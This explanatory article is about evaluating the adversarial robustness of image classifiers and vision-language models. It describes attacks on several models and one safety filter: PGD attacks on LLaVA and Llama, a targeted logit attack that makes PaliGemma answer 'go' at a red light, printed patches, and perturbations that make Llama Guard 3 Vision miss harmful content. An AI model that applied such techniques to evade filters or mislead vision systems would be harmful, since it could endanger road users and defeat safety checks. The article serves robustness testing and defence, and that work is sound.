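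A physical attacker may have easier options than an adversarial example. Research papers often describe a subtly altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and always works. Since signs also fall over in the wind, self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

They also attacked the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. Drawing random lines across a digit produced an error after a median of six queries. Altering only the background reduced accuracy to 0%. The digits stayed readable in both cases, but the changes were far outside the budget used in training.

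An attacker who can choose the image may not need to alter it. Full adversarial fine-tuning, though intended as a defence, made this kind of attack easier on Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 transformer. Someone submitting random test images would find an error after about 7 attempts on average, compared with about 27 after ordinary fine-tuning.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2018 paper, disagreed with part of this argument. For security, Goodfellow wrote, the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and transfer them to other models. Whether a defence is worthwhile then depends on how often attackers appear. Let C₀ and R₀ be clean and robust accuracy before adversarial training, and C₁ and R₁ the same figures afterwards. If an attacker supplies a share p of the inputs, adversarial training reduces the total number of errors when

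p > (C₀ − C₁) / ((C₀ − C₁) + (R₁ − R₀)).

With Wang and colleagues' AutoAttack results, the threshold is 21% for CIFAR-10 and 60% for TinyImageNet. Few services receive that many attacks. However, the formula weights all errors equally, and a single successful attack on a face-recognition lock may matter more than many ordinary mistakes.

### What attackers have been seen doing

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and harms involving AI, for evidence of how attackers behave. They found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

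Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples, and human experts had to check them. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training set. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found evasion techniques known for decades.

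This sample could not have revealed every kind of attack. If an attacker had used gradients to make the detector confident that a page was harmless, that page would not have been among the pages it was uncertain about. A successful evasion may also never reach a public database. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

The evidence has improved little since then. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detection, still relies on their finding. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) reviewed nine sources on robustness testing and noted that none was a field study of adversarial incidents in production.

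Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. But the third-placed team was the first to submit and the winners were the last, so the attack with fewer queries may have taken more human time. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, none counted human effort and three gave a cost in money.

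### Why test with small changes anyway?

A small-norm test checks a necessary condition for robustness. A change within 8/255 normally leaves an image's content intact, so a model that withstands every content-preserving change must also withstand changes this small. One adversarial example within that budget therefore shows that the model is not robust to all content-preserving changes. But a model that passes may still fail on cropping, added lines or disguises, which the test does not cover. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, call this kind of robustness necessary but not sufficient.

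A worst-case test also doesn't depend on predicting what attackers will do. Spammers change their methods once filters recognise the old ones, so a test built from last year's spam can quickly go out of date. Carlini and colleagues add that worst-case tests are useful even without an attacker, because if someone deliberately trying to make a system fail can't, chance events are unlikely to. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) similarly argues for treating the test as a simpler stand-in for worst-case behaviour in high-stakes uses.

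The tester uses gradients to search for errors, but an attacker doesn't have to, because a label-only attack can find errors in the same region by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the objection about real attackers this way, assuming an attacker who runs a similar search but picks candidate changes at random.

A fixed budget makes results comparable and defines the problem precisely, but Rando and colleagues note that even this problem remains largely unsolved after a decade. They argue that if researchers can't make progress on it, there is little hope for problems that nobody can define exactly. They also ask researchers to say whether a paper studies a real security weakness or aims at scientific understanding, because the two aims require different evidence.

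The reply is strongest for services that accept uploaded files, where an attacker controls every pixel, and weaker for cameras, where the attacker may have no way to produce the change found in testing. It also doesn't answer Gilmer and colleagues' objection to treating a good score as evidence of security. They observed that the best defences against norm-bounded changes did not seem to protect against other threats.

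### Attacks outside the chosen norm

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks per model. Besides the usual norm-bounded attacks, these included shifting colours, bending parts of the image and altering it through JPEG compression.

To compare attacks of different difficulty, they divide a model's accuracy under each attack by the best accuracy that any model achieves under it, and multiply by 100. The result is the competitiveness ratio. This invented example shows how an average can hide a failure:

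| | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Colour change | Bending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best known accuracy | 60% | 70% | 80% | 50% |
| This model's accuracy | 57% | 63% | 72% | 4% |
| Competitiveness ratio | 95 | 90 | 90 | 8 |

The average ratio is 71 and the lowest is 8. An attacker who can choose the method will choose bending.

Dai and colleagues found that defences had improved on average, but in the worst case all 16 models did worse than random guessing. The worst-case result is so low partly because a single attack type at its strongest setting can determine it. Scores for each attack type are more useful to a developer than the average or worst-case score, since some types may be impossible in a given product. Talluri reports a similar gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 models.

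A tester can check some changes outside the norms without an attack library. Moving a picture by one pixel is barely visible but usually counts as a large change in every norm. The code below reuses `fmodel`, `images` and `labels` from the Foolbox test and tries every shift of up to three pixels in each direction:

```python
pad = torch.nn.functional.pad
padded = pad(images, (3, 3, 3, 3), mode="reflect")
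h, w = images.shape[-2:]
correct = torch.ones_like(labels, dtype=torch.bool)

for i in range(7):
    for j in range(7):
        moved = padded[:, :, i:i + h, j:j + w]
        correct &= fmodel(moved).argmax(dim=-1) == labels

print("correct under all shifts:", correct.float().mean())
```

The 49 positions include the original one. Because the code tries every permitted change, the result is exact for these images, whereas PGD gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

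### Printed patches and cameras

An adversarial patch is a small area, often a printed sticker, that an attacker can fill with any pattern. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) cites studies that describe patches and stickers as among the most common physical attacks on vision models. A 50 × 50 patch covers about 5% of a 224 × 224 image, but its colours can take any value, so a test with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 excludes it. An ℓ0 budget doesn't describe it well either, because it allows the altered pixels to be scattered across the whole image.

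Tiny changes across a whole image often stop fooling a classifier once the image is photographed. In conference slides, Hammel shows an altered stop sign that a classifier labels "speed limit 50" with 99.9% confidence when given the digital file, but "stop" with 97.6% confidence when given a smartphone photograph of the same image. This example covers only one sign and one model. Kurakin and colleagues found in 2016 that many adversarial images still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed, so a camera is not a dependable defence.

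NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* warns that an adversarial patch optimised for one position is unlikely to work as a sticker, because placement, lighting, shadows and camera noise all affect it. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues used against randomised defences. The attacker randomly moves, rotates and brightens the patch during the search and averages the gradients, which favours patterns that work under many conditions.

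A digital test can reveal a weakness in a model that receives camera images, but only physical trials can measure how often someone could exploit it. A useful report would give the number of photographs, the distances, angles and lighting, and the share that the model misclassified with and without the adversarial patch.

### Resizing, cropping and compression

Most services process an image before it reaches the model, and this can weaken an attack that ignores the processing. Suppose a service halves an image's width and height by averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels. If an attacker moves each colour value up or down by 8 steps independently at random, many of the changes cancel, and the average size of the change after resizing is 3 steps. An attack that computes its gradient through the resizing step moves all four values in a block the same way, so the full 8 steps remain.

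Cropping changes where the attacker's pattern falls in the model's input. An attack optimized for one position may fail at another, but the attacker can also use expectation over transformation to optimize it for a range of crops. JPEG compression gives little protection once the attacker uses BPDA, as in the web-shop tests described earlier.

Tests should include the deployed pipeline. Testing only the model can make a service look weaker than it is, because uploading removes some of the attack's changes to the image. Running an ordinary attack through the pipeline can make the service look stronger than it is, because the attack may fail for reasons that an informed attacker could overcome. Reporting results for both an ordinary attack and one adapted to the pipeline shows how much of the protection depends on the attacker not knowing the pipeline.

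### Query limits, filters and human reviewers

A live service can restrict attacks that need thousands of queries by charging for each query, limiting the number per account or looking for long series of almost identical images. The charge may not deter attackers, since the 20,000 queries that Chen and colleagues allowed HopSkipJump would cost $20 at a hypothetical price of $1 per 1,000 images. Losing the account after a few suspicious uploads is a more serious obstacle.

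Published success rates may also overstate what such attacks achieve in practice. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that studies had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. The paper's own direct attacks on cloud image services were less effective, and it attributes the difference to common mistakes in earlier tests. Query limits also fail to stop some attacks. An attack prepared on a public backbone needs no queries during the search, and Gilmer and colleagues' random lines needed only about six.

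The classifier is often one of several components. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning layer at the end. The final decision draws on several layers and isn't immediate. This makes a label-only attack much harder, because the attacker can't easily tell how the classifier responded to a particular image.

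When people review a model's uncertain cases, fooling the model may not be enough for an attack to succeed. The phishing detector, for example, passed such cases to experts. A minimum-norm attack stops just past the decision boundary, where a model is typically least certain, so this kind of review might catch many of the images that the test counts as successful attacks. A system-level test would count an attack as successful only if the wrong answer is confident enough to avoid review. It should also report how many ordinary images go to reviewers, since their time is limited. The phishing experts had 9,000 cases to check each month, or about 290 a day.

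An automatic filter adds less protection if it can be fooled by the same attacks as the model. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) cites a test of Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's filter for harmful images and text. With PGD changes of up to 8/255, the filter misclassified 70% of harmful content, up from 21%.

### Testing vision-language models

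A vision-language model answers questions about images in text. It usually consists of an image encoder, a language model and a connector that converts the encoder's output into input for the language model. The gradient passes through all three back to the pixels, so PGD works in much the same way as on a classifier, except that the loss measures how low a probability the model assigns to the expected answer.

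In December 2025, Fox and colleagues ran PGD on two older open models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision. They used 500 questions from VQA v2, a set of questions about photographs, each answered by several people. The last column for each model gives the drop in accuracy as a share of its clean accuracy.

| ε | LLaVA accuracy | Drop in points | Share lost | Llama accuracy | Drop in points | Share lost |
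|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.4% | – | – | 42.8% | – | – |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 7.0 | 8% | 36.2% | 6.6 | 15% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 8.4 | 10% | 33.0% | 9.8 | 23% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 10.6 | 12% | 36.2% | 6.6 | 15% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 20.0 | 23% | 37.4% | 5.4 | 13% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 36.0 | 41% | 31.4% | 10.2 | 25% |

Llama's clean accuracy was 41.6% in the last run. Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama was more robust in relative terms, particularly at large budgets, because its accuracy fell by fewer points than LLaVA's. But Llama started with far lower accuracy, and at budgets up to 16/255 it lost a larger share of its correct answers than LLaVA did.

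The attack was probably too weak to support either ranking. Llama's accuracy was higher at 128/255 (37.4%) than at 4/255 (32.4%), which is one of the usual signs of a failed attack. At 255/255, an attacker can replace the photograph with any picture, yet LLaVA still answered 51.4% of the questions correctly. An attacker could choose a misleading picture for each question, even though a model can guess some answers from the question alone. The attack used 5 to 30 steps and low-precision arithmetic, either of which may have weakened it. Fox and colleagues also cite earlier targeted attacks on a LLaVA model that succeeded more than 80% of the time at budgets from 1/255 to 64/255.

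Llama's clean accuracy is below the 75.2% Meta reports on the full dataset, which is another reason for caution. Fox and colleagues suspect their own prompts, image processing or generation settings caused the gap. As with a fine-tuned classifier, a tester should resolve such a discrepancy before running any attack. The test still shows that small changes to an image can reduce the accuracy of both models.

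In January 2026, NVIDIA demonstrated a targeted attack on PaliGemma 2, a small open model from Google. The model received a picture of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?" It answered "stop". A language model gives a logit to every token, meaning each word or piece of a word that it could produce next, so the attack could use the gap between two logits as its loss:

L = −(z_go − z_stop).

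Minimising this loss raises the logit for "go" relative to "stop". After four steps, the logits were 13.1 for "stop" and 11.8 for "go". After eight steps, they were 9.1 and 13.3, and the model's answer had changed to "go".

The same method made the model answer "eject". An ordinary traffic-light classifier could only confuse the classes its developer had chosen, but a language model can output any token in its vocabulary. Software designed to handle "stop" or "go" therefore also needs a safe response to any other output. The demonstration used one picture, a fixed question and full access to the model, so it shows that such an attack is possible but is little evidence of how often it would work on a road.

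### When is a text answer wrong?

A classifier is wrong when its label differs from the true one. With text, "stop", "please wait" and "the light is red" may all be correct answers to the same question, and "I can't tell" may be a failure or a sensible refusal. The tester has to choose a rule:

| Rule for success | Suitable for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen word replaces another | fixed one-word answers | misses equivalent wording |
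| The answer no longer matches a reference | short factual answers | counts some paraphrases as errors and some errors as matches |
| Another model judges the answer | open-ended answers | the judge can be wrong, or the attack can fool it too |
| The system carries out a forbidden action | agents that use software | needs a realistic test environment |

Fox and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched, contained or was part of a reference answer. By that rule, "I do not know" counts as correct whenever a reference answer is "no", because "not" contains "no". Such matches could hide a successful attack.

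Using a language model as the judge creates other problems, according to Rando and colleagues. In tests for harmful answers, many judges count anything other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence could also use the same judge to block its own bad answers and get a perfect score without being safe by any other standard. Developers of commercial models also update them without notice, so another tester may be unable to repeat the result.

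In a careful test of a vision-language model, testers fix the prompt, the generation settings and the rule for what counts as a correct answer before the attack begins. They apply the same rule to unaltered images, and a person checks a sample of the scoring decisions. Questions with a few fixed answers are the easiest to score, but they cover only a small part of what these models do.

### What the EU AI Act and NIST ask for

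Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures against manipulated training data, tampered pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make a model err, which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion. Because the Act covers pre-trained components, the provider of a fine-tuned model can't simply leave the backbone out of the security assessment.

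An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as certain kinds of biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most pet or flower classifiers are in neither group.

The US standards institute NIST published the current edition of its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in 2025. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage of a system's life when they occur. Evasion is one category, and others include poisoning and attacks on privacy. The guidance is voluntary and gives testers a common vocabulary for describing a threat model.

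Neither Article 15 nor the NIST taxonomy prescribes a toolkit, a norm, a value of ε or a minimum robust accuracy. Article 15 requires measures appropriate to the circumstances and risks, and requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. A score of 45% under AutoAttack at 8/255 therefore doesn't by itself establish whether a system complies. The provider has to explain why the test fits the attackers the system is likely to face.

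Some toolkits now produce reports that can organise evidence of robustness. Talluri's AUTO-ART links its results to the EU AI Act and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) introduces AURORA, a tool for tabular data, where the distance norms used for images make little sense. AURORA gives less weight to adversarial examples that are invalid or implausibly far from the original, and reports standard and worst-case results separately. However, a tool's own pass mark has no legal force under Article 15 of the EU AI Act.
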